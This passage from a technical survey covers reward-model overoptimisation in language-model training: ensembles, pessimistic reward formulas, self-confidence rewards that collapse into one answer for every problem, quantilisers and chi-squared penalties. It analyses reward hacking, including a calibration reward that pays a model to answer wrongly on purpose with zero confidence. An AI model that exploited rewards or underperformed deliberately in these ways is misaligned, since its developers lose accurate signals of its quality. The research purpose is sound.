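Each of these faults plausibly comes from what the reward models learned. In the Reddit data, people preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and the policies took both to an extreme. A short, vague news summary contains little that could be false. As the algebra of shared error implies, disagreement cannot reveal a fault that every member rewards. The evidence that every member rewards the fault is weaker for lists, because only three of the five individual reward models led to about 50% lists. Eisenstein and colleagues illustrate the faults with an ensemble that averages the scores, and a rule that gave more weight to the other two models might have done better on lists.

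### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Much of the difference comes from what each study uses as ground truth. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the gold model's score defines quality, so if it scores long answers higher, long answers are better. In the human data, raters prefer longer answers even though length is only a rough sign of quality, and every reward model trained on those data learns that preference. The ensembles in the gold-model study could still share errors, because their members had the same pretraining and were all much smaller than the gold model, but they could not share errors that came from raters' habits.

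Ensembles helped more when Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Every member trained on the same flipped labels, but the flips followed no pattern that all members would learn in the same way. Small differences in training can then lead members to fit different parts of the noise, and averaging cancels much of the resulting error, which would explain the larger benefit. Averaging does not cancel the effect of systematic habits among raters, because members learn those in the same way.

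The amount of training also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues mostly followed single runs for 3,000 steps, though a 10,000-step run was also stable.

The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models, that the ensemble mean is hard to improve on in best-of-n sampling, and that reinforcement learning can still exploit an ensemble. The claim that ensembles eliminate overoptimisation holds for a gold model when training includes a KL penalty, but it fails on the human data, which are closer to what developers face.

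### One formula for pessimistic rewards

The mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty look like unrelated choices. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They replace the single score of an answer with a probability distribution p(r) over its possible rewards, for example one that gives each ensemble member's score the same probability. An imagined adversary then swaps p for a less favourable distribution q, but pays for moving away from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

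$$\tilde r=\min_q\;\Big\{\mathbb E_q[r]+b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

A small b makes it cheap to move far from p, so the result is more pessimistic. To solve the problem, let Z be the average of e^(−r/b) under p, and define a distribution that shifts probability towards low rewards:

$$q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/b}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms gives log p(r) = log q\*(r) + r/b + log Z. Substituting this into the KL divergence turns the adversary's total into

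$$\mathbb E_q[r]+b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)-b\log Z$$

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and its lowest value is zero, at q = q\*. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r=-b\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big]$$

If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance v, the average of e^(−r/b) is e^(−μ/b + v/(2b²)), so

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{v}{2b}$$

With a mean of 2, a variance of 1 and b = 0.5, the effective reward is 2 − 1 = 1. The 1 subtracted is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b) = 1.

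When b is very large, e^(−r/b) is close to 1 − r/b, and the formula reduces to the mean. As b goes to zero, the lowest score dominates the average, and the effective reward approaches that score. For an ensemble of K members whose lowest score is m, the average of e^(−r/b) lies between e^(−m/b)/K and e^(−m/b), so the effective reward lies between m and m + b log K.

Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 3 and a fifth gives it −2. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4.

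| b | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2b) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18.00 |

The two columns agree when b is large. At b = 0.1, the variance penalty gives −18, far below the lowest score from any reward model. The exact formula never gives a value below that lowest score.

Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance form as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. But the variance is also hard to estimate. With five members and normally distributed scores, its estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

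They also propose setting b equal to c, the strength of the KL penalty, which would leave one fewer number to tune. They note that b and c have different roles and need not be equal, and the earlier experiments give a reason to doubt the proposal. Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5, which corresponds to b = 1, worked best for best-of-n. Their PPO runs used c = 0.01, and setting b to that value would give λ = 50, a hundred times larger.

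The pessimism comes from the adversary, not from the uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian approach leads to the same formula with both signs reversed. This approach treats e^(r/b) as proportional to the probability that an answer is optimal and averages over the uncertain reward. In the normal example, uncertainty then raises the effective reward from 2 to 3. A developer who only wants to account for uncertainty could therefore train a policy that seeks it out.

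The paper reports no experiments, and the formula is only as good as the distribution p. For example, if all five reward models give a bad answer a score of 8, the effective reward is 8 for every value of b.

### Newer and cheaper uncertainty penalties

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) changes the KL penalty instead of lowering the reward. Its version of PPO multiplies each answer's contribution to the penalty by the variance of that answer's reward, so the policy stays closer to its starting point where the reward is uncertain.

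In their most informative test, the policy was GPT-2, a small 2019 model, and the reward came from ten models with 2 billion parameters each. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. They trained 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the weighted one. With the weighted penalty, the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. The average true reward was 0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the weighted one, a difference well within chance.

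Banerjee and colleagues also tested models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the risk of a worse policy fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. In these tests, a large language model gave a range of plausible scores for each answer. Training used a random score from the range, and the midpoint counted as the true score. The uncertainty estimate was therefore correct by construction and the errors averaged zero for every answer, neither of which is true of real reward models. The weighted penalty is also weakest where the reward models agree, so it does the least to stop the policy from exploiting errors they share.

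Large ensembles are expensive, especially if each member needs its own pretraining run. Hahami and colleagues list several cheaper designs:

- One type of ensemble shares a frozen language model and gives each member only its own small output layer.
- Bayesian last-layer methods produce a mean and a variance from a single pass through the network.
- Weight averaging merges the members into one reward model, which makes it more robust but removes the disagreement.

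Another design that needs little compute is to train a small set of added weights for each ensemble member. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the members then differ only in their fine-tuning. Their results suggest that members that share a pretrained model will also share more errors. Gleave and Irving had earlier suspected that a shared pretrained model was why their reward-model ensembles performed poorly. The ensembles that need the least compute are therefore likely to miss the errors that a strong search finds.

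Disagreement among annotators can serve as a second signal of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) lowers the reward where annotators disagree, as well as where an ensemble of value networks disagrees, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking. The experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators, so they provide little evidence about language models.

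### Conservative training that may backfire

Developers sometimes train a policy on stored preference data and then optimise it against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping the policy close to its starting point in the first stage makes the second stage less safe.

Their policy was Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. They first trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a coefficient controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. They used coefficients of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then optimised each policy against a proxy reward, the average of three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each. The true objective was accuracy on school mathematics problems. They divided the proxy reward and the accuracy each by its absolute value at the start of training, subtracted the scaled accuracy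 from the scaled reward, and summed the positive gaps over training. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative policy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

These numbers are weak evidence for the claim. Sahoo and colleagues report one run per coefficient, and three unrelated results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with the coefficient, so the runs differed in more than their first stage. The gap was negative for most of training, and the total ignores negative gaps. In the least conservative run, the gap fell to −3 million, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero.

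The proposed explanation also has problems. According to Sahoo and colleagues, conservative training makes the policy's answers less varied, which leads it into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But their proof shows that the entropy of the answers rises with the coefficient, and the measured entropies were nearly identical, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative policy's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data. Disagreement between the reward models did rise with the coefficient, from 1.80 to 2.09. No run penalised that disagreement, so the experiment does not show whether pessimism about the reward itself would have helped.

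## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own confidence?

Developers can train a language model without labels or a reward model by rewarding it for its own confidence. They have tried this mostly on mathematics and science problems, where correct answers are expensive to collect but a model can generate any number of attempts. Because the reward is the uncertainty signal, training raises the model's measured confidence whether or not its answers improve.

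### Confidence signals

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each choice it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy is the entropy of these probabilities, averaged over the answer. It is low if the model strongly prefers one token at almost every position. A related measure, the probability of the whole answer, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

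Both measures depend on the wording of an answer as well as its content. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect made-up answers, mostly avoids this. To compute it, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and takes the entropy of the groups' shares. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers "Canberra" five times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" twice. The entropy is 1.49 bits over the three wordings but 0.72 bits over the two meanings. For problems with a short final answer, such as a number, a simpler measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer. A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

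These signals contain some information about errors as long as training has not rewarded them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that the most common of 32 answers was right more often than a single answer on three sets of competition problems. Stated confidence tends to be too high, and Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, both for pretrained models and for models trained with reinforcement learning.

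Semantic entropy misses a mistake that the model makes every time, just as disagreement in a deep ensemble misses errors that its members share. If the model answered "Sydney" ten times, the semantic entropy of those answers would be zero.

### From signal to reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a measure called self-certainty. For an answer y to a prompt x, it is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution U over the vocabulary to the model's predictions p_t:

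$$r_{\text{cert}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_t\big)$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has a self-certainty of 0, (0.9, 0.1) has 0.51 and (0.99, 0.01) has 1.61. Self-certainty grows without limit as the probabilities of the rejected tokens approach zero.

Shafayat and colleagues reward agreement instead. The model writes N answers to a problem, and each one earns

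$$r_{\text{vote}}(x,y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ ends in the most common final answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With either reward, training compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, and makes the answers above the average more probable.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. In a vote of 32 samples, the wrong answer wins about 99% of the time, so training almost always reinforces it. If the percentages were reversed, the right answer would win just as reliably.

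He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how far one round of training can move the model. Let p be the probability of the winning answer, and let β be the strength of a KL penalty that keeps the model near its state at the start of the round. The best policy for that round gives the winning answer a probability of

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

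With β = 1, the wrong answer in the example rises from 70% to 86%, then 95%, then 98% over three rounds, while the right answer falls from 30% to 2%. In practice, each update moves the model only part of this way, but the penalties are also much weaker. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which makes e^(1/β) equal to e^1000, so the penalty hardly limits the final result.

He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer to a problem never changes and becomes more probable with every update, its probability converges to 1. (These two assumptions aren't enough when each update moves the model only part of the way to its target, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1.) The final model always gives the answer it initially favoured, and reaches it through the same lines of reasoning as before. They also extend the analysis to rewards based on token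 probabilities, and conclude that all such rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences.

Sharpening alone would be fairly harmless. A model that always gave the answer it gave most often before training would be about as accurate as a majority vote among the original model's answers, which is usually more accurate than a single answer. Longer training runs have ended with much lower accuracy than that.

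### One answer for every problem

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on 16 problems per step with 32 answers to each. They used three training sets and tested the model on other competition problems. On two of the sets, training with the majority-vote reward worked about as well as training on correct answers. The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. With the majority-vote reward on this set, test accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with correct answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The peak was 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached.

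When accuracy collapsed, the model's reward and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with some incoherent text and the final answer 1. This maximises the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority vote.

The theorem from He et al. does not predict this outcome, because it assumes that the most common answer to each problem stays the same. Another experiment by Shafayat et al. suggests that this assumption failed. They used the original model's majority answers as fixed labels throughout training. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was similar to the best achieved with changing votes.

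Either of two signals outside the reward would have revealed the collapse, even though the agreement between samples suggested near-perfect confidence. The text before the final answer was close to random, so its token entropy was very high, and the KL divergence had risen sharply.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed the same kind of collapse on science problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on majority votes, and by step 846 it gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. Its reasoning was still coherent. On a question about a sucrose solution, the model worked out the correct answer, 68.4 g, and then answered 0.

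Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model answering 0 to every mathematics problem would be rewarded under majority voting, even when 0 is wrong. Their alternative rewards an answer if the intermediate reasoning steps make it more probable than the rival answers in other samples. They report accuracy close to or above that of training on correct answers. But if every sample ends in 0, there are no rival answers, so every step counts as consistent and this part of the reward is at its maximum. A separate bonus for varied reasoning is meant to keep the samples from becoming too similar.

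### How other confidence rewards fail

He and colleagues compared five rewards on the DAPO problems, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without further training for conversation. They tuned the settings separately for each reward. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

- **Probability of the whole answer:** answers became too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has 0.00003.
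- **Average entropy or average log-probability per token:** answers became repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 400 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.11 without changing the reasoning.
- **Self-certainty and majority vote:** accuracy declined more slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

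The time to collapse depended heavily on the original model. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach the point where fewer than 1% of their rewards matched the true ones. The models that lasted longest also tended to gain the most from training on correct answers. In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, only a model specialised in mathematics improved steadily with majority votes. Llama-3.2-3B, a general-purpose model that had failed, benefited from them after further training on mathematical text and worked solutions.

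### When training stays stable

Training did not collapse when the set of problems was small. He et al. trained models for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems were stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason. Once all the samples for a problem agree, every answer earns the same reward, so none is above average and training on that problem stops changing the model. With a few dozen problems, this happens before the model has changed much. With a large dataset, training continues on problems where the samples still disagree, and the model can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to every problem.

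Small training sets are common in test-time training, which adapts a model to the unlabelled problems it is about to answer. When He et al. trained on the 40 problems of a mathematics competition, accuracy rose and then held steady, both on those problems and on a different competition.

Stable training does not require correct votes, however. He and colleagues also picked 32 problems for which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on every problem, yet accuracy on two other competitions improved. These gains can't have come from learning right answers to the training problems. Some may have come from learning the expected answer format, an explanation for quick gains that He and colleagues cite from earlier work.

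They also trained on single problems, rewarding average log-probability. In 22 of 25 cases, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Training on a problem that the model had answered confidently but wrongly could still correct its answers to two other problems. But these were the same two that the model had corrected when trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to correct this way.

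### Gains from self-certainty

The best results for a confidence reward come from Intuitor, a method by Zhao and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared self-certainty with two other rewards. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (competition problems) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
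|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse than the other rewards on mathematics and clearly better on programming, although the training set contained no programming problems. Rewards assigned at random made the model much worse, so the gains depended on the reward. The improvement on programming also depended on the KL penalty. With a penalty of 0.0001 instead of 0.005, accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 9.0%, no better than before training.

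Self-certainty also remained higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones on MATH500. It separated the two better after training on self-certainty than after training on correct answers.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the policy had started appending an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the reward while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model was the scorer. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels make training more stable, but a fixed label rewards only one final answer per problem. A frozen scorer, like a learned reward model, can give a high score to any text, including text unlike anything it was meant to judge.

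Later studies found self-certainty less reliable. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, training on it made every model collapse in every subject tested, in one case after about 200 steps. Zhao and colleagues may have stopped too early to see this, since one pass through 7,500 problems at 128 per step takes only 59 steps. But they used a much higher learning rate than Rahman and colleagues, so the step counts are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues' original settings made larger models collapse at the start of training, so they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers per problem.

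### Comparing stated confidence with the truth

If correct answers are available for the training problems, developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In Tan and colleagues' analysis, the model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns f(c) if the answer is correct and g(c) if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

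$$p\,f(c)+(1-p)\,g(c)$$

With the Brier score as the reward, an answer given with confidence c scores f(c) = −(1−c)² if it is correct and g(c) = −c² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when c = p. For p = 0.6, that expected reward is −0.24. But the model can get 0, the maximum, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

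Adding 1 for every correct answer removes the incentive. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes p − p(1−p) = p², which grows with p, the chance of being right. In general, when honest confidence maximises the expected reward, that maximum changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p), where f and g are the rewards for correct and wrong answers at a given confidence. To keep the maximum from falling as p rises, a correct answer must receive at least as large a reward as a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since f should rise with confidence and g should fall, it is enough to check this at confidences near zero.

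A heavier penalty for poor calibration can fail this test. If the penalty has weight k, then f(c) = 1 − k(1−c)² and g(c) = −kc². Near zero confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so when k is above 1 the model can gain by answering some problems wrongly on purpose. With k = 3, an honest attempt at a problem with p = 0.5 earns −0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. At p = 0.9, the honest attempt earns 0.63 on average. The model would maximise its reward by deliberately failing every problem with p below two thirds and attempting the rest, and its stated confidence would still be accurate. A logarithmic penalty has this problem at any weight, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero.

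Tan and colleagues report that models did exploit such rewards selectively on practical datasets, while rewards that pass the test resisted exploitation.

### Letting the model check its answers

Some answers are much easier to check than to find, such as solutions to the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 of these puzzles. Each model wrote an expression and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. That judgement was the reward.

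Both models became more accurate with this reward than with an average log-probability reward. The judgements became less reliable around step 200, as the policy started to exploit them, but then recovered. The true reward kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

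He and colleagues class this as an external reward because it relies on answers being easier to check than to produce. They expect such rewards to keep working as models improve. But the same network wrote and judged the answers, and its errors as a judge were exploitable for a time. A short program could have checked the arithmetic exactly. The argument that a check does not get worse as the policy improves applies better to programs like this, compilers and proof checkers than to a model's judgement of its own work.

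## Does it help to search less or to collect new labels?

Even if an uncertainty signal misses some of a proxy's errors, it can still help to keep a search away from the highest-scoring candidates, or to measure the candidates the search finds and use the results to correct the proxy.

### Choosing at random from the top

A quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted source of candidates, called the base distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed the method, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The base distribution might be the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them, or the answers a language model gives before any training on a reward.

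Let D(a) be the base probability of candidate a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Candidates in the top fraction have Q(a) = D(a)/q and the others have Q(a) = 0, with a possible value in between at the boundary. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm a candidate does, and is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base. The proof does not depend on the proxy's accuracy, so the limit holds however wrong the proxy is.

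In the earlier search of 10,000 candidates, 9,905 passed the detector, and the five of those with the highest scores were bad. Picking the highest-scoring candidate therefore always gives a bad one. A quantiliser with q = 1% picks at random from the top 99, so its chance of picking a bad candidate is about 5%. With q = 10%, the chance is about 0.5%.

Searching less lowers quality when the proxy is right. Suppose the good candidates' true quality is normally distributed and the proxy ranks them correctly. The best of them is then about 3.9 standard deviations above average, while a good candidate picked from the top 1% averages 2.7 and one from the top 10% averages 1.8.

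Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it makes no answer more than n times as probable as before. Drawing 100 of the 9,905 candidates at random and keeping the best gives a bad one 4.9% of the time, and good picks average 2.5. The quantiliser with q = 1% gets 2.7 at almost the same risk, because it gives the highest-scoring candidates as much extra probability as the limit allows. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

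### When a quantiliser gives little protection

The bound is useful only if the base is safe. If 2% of the base's answers are harmful, a quantiliser with q = 1% could produce harmful answers every time. A quantiliser also can't choose a design that the base never produces. MIRI adds that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factors multiply. If a system picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as probable as they are under the base.

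Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden part that the proxy leaves out. The guarantee also needs an upper limit on this hidden part, and it weakens as that limit rises. Suppose 99% of the base's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and 1% have a hidden harm of 990. The hidden part averages zero, so the base looks safe, but a quantiliser with q = 1% might pick only the harmful actions. If hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden harms do, Carey shows that either copying the base or maximising the proxy has the best guarantee.

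Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true score rewarded it for moving forward without falling. The quantilisers learned to imitate the best-scoring demonstrations by human players. On all three tasks, they beat a system trained to maximise the proxy. But only the quantiliser with q = 1% on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, and quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. It had just 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% provided only about four to learn from.

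An author replying on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantiliser an open problem. One can imitate a quantiliser with a language model by sampling 1,000 answers and picking one of the ten best at random, but this has to be repeated for every prompt.

### KL and chi-squared limits

A KL penalty also keeps a policy near its starting point, but it allows rare answers to become far more common, which is why heavy-tailed errors can defeat it. The chi-squared divergence is stricter about this. For a policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is

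$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose training raises the total share of a set of faulty answers from one in a million to 10% and keeps the other answers in the same proportions to each other. The KL divergence from the original model is then 1.06 nats, about the same as for choosing the best of seven answers. The chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, compared with 2.8 for the best of seven.

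Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a chi-squared limit protects the true reward. For a language model the argument is short. Rescale the proxy P and the true reward T so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting policy's answers, and let r be their correlation there. Then P = rT + E, where the error E is uncorrelated with T and has a standard deviation of √(1−r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of E under the new policy is at most √((1−r²)χ²), so

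$$\mathbb E_\pi[T]\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\mathbb E_\pi[P]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If proxy scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with true reward, the worst-case change in true reward from picking the highest-scoring answer is +0.45 standard deviations with 5 answers, +0.37 with 10, close to zero with 20, and −2.1 with 100. If the errors are also normally distributed, picking the best of 100 improves true reward by 2.0 standard deviations.

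Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on five tasks. For two of these tasks, the table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. In the language-model task, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. In the glucose task, a policy gave insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy put too much weight on saving money.

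| Training | Language model | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | same as above | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | same as above | −47.6 |

For the language model, the difference between the KL and chi-squared penalties is smaller than the KL penalty's variation between runs (0.27), so the evidence that chi-squared works better is weak. In the glucose task, it mattered far more whether the penalty applied to actions or to states. Giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change in actions, but it can add up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states a policy reaches prevents this. Penalties on actions and on states are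 equivalent when a language model gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

The two penalties also lead to different policies. With a KL penalty of strength c, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/c), where r is now the proxy score. With a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the factor is (r − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The constant λ is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Raising a score by 10 multiplies the KL factor by about 22,000 when c = 1, but adds 10 to the chi-squared factor when β = 1.

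*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the chi-squared rule without training the policy, though the user still has to choose β. The algorithm samples answers and accepts each with a probability that depends on its factor. Scores have a limited range, so the factor does too. As a result, drawing more samples makes no difference beyond some number. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n grew, while the new algorithm's accuracy did not fall.

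Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection rule can fully make up for a poor reward model. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, and let C be one plus the chi-squared divergence of a good policy from the starting one. Every method has a worst case in which it falls short of the good policy by at least ¼√(Cε²). For example, suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers are good, and the good policy samples from only those answers in their original proportions, so C is 100. A reward model that is wrong by one point on all of them and right on the rest has an ε² of only 0.01, but the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.25.

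According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), some researchers argued that year for dropping the KL penalty altogether, to save memory and let the model explore more. That may be reasonable when an exact check supplies the reward. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on a learned reward without a penalty, it ended far below its starting point.

### Deciding when to stop

With true labels for some answers, developers can stop the search where true quality peaks, as Khalaf and colleagues do with HedgeTune. But labels on the starting policy's answers give a poor estimate of quality under a strong search. Estimating the quality of best-of-n from these labels requires weighting each answer by how often it would win, and the few best-scoring answers get most of the weight. By a standard formula, m labels then provide about as much information as m/(1 + χ²) equally weighted ones. For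 the best of 100 answers, 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 20, and for the best of 1,000, they are equivalent to about 2. Labelling answers that the search has chosen avoids this loss of information.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a stopping rule that needs no true labels, only an upper bound on the angle between the proxy reward and the true one. Training stops as soon as its current direction could lower some reward within that angle. In the earlier example of accuracy and polish, the true reward and the proxy are 37 degrees apart. When the system reaches the limit on effort, its new direction is 72 degrees from the proxy. Since 72 and 37 add up to more than 90, the rule stops training there, where the true reward is 13.3, its peak on that path. If the proxy had been correct, stopping there would have left the reward at 16.7 when it could have reached 20.

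The researchers who proposed the rule acknowledge that it can lose a lot of reward and that the angles take a lot of compute to calculate. A commenter suspects that it would usually stop too early to be useful. If the proxy is badly wrong in the region a search reaches, which is the case Wentworth warned about, no reliable limit on the angle is available.

### Uncertainty as a reason to measure

When new measurements are possible, uncertainty can be a reason to try a candidate. Bayesian optimisation alternates between fitting a model to the measurements so far and choosing the next candidate to measure. In the GP-UCB rule, which Srinivas and colleagues analysed in 2010, the model is a Gaussian process with a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every candidate. The rule measures the candidate with the highest

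$$\mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)$$

Suppose molecule A has a predicted strength of 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and molecule B has a predicted strength of 6 with a standard deviation of 2. If the score is the prediction plus β times the standard deviation, with β = 2, A scores 9 and B scores 10, so the laboratory measures B. If the result is 5 and the measurement noise is 0.5, the estimate for B becomes 5.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. B now scores 6.0 and A still scores 9, so the laboratory measures A next. A pessimistic score subtracts the same kind of term instead of adding it.

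If the true value f is always within βσ of the prediction, the chosen candidate x̂ and the best candidate x\* satisfy

$$f(x^*)\;\le\;\mu(x^*)+\beta\sigma(x^*)\;\le\;\mu(\hat x)+\beta\sigma(\hat x)\;\le\;f(\hat x)+2\beta\sigma(\hat x)$$

The loss is at most 2βσ(x̂), and measuring x̂ reduces σ(x̂). If the candidate is poor, the measurement corrects the model's prediction. Without the measurement, the bonus does harm: an engineer who used it to choose a molecule to build straight away would pick B, with an expected strength of 6, over A, with 8. A search through millions of designs would do worse, because the bonus would lead it to the designs where the model is most uncertain.

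Measurement also changes which failures of the uncertainty signal matter. Offline, the dangerous errors are overestimates shared by every member of the ensemble. Measuring the molecules the search picks exposes these errors, even though the ensemble gave no warning. Shared underestimates are harder to discover, because if every member underrates an excellent molecule with hardly any disagreement, the search may never measure it.

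The correction works only if the measurements are real. Ma and Zhao prove that a search can use predictions freely to choose what to try next, and its conclusions remain valid as long as they rest only on real measurements. They also construct a two-candidate case in which the search counts predictions as measurements. The model rates the worse candidate higher, its predictions reinforce that rating, and the search certifies the wrong answer with probability one without taking a single real measurement. In their experiments, screening candidates with an audited surrogate cut the number of measurements per certified design by a factor of 25 when the audit and training overhead was spread over many designs, and by a factor of 14 in a campaign of 100 designs with all overhead included.

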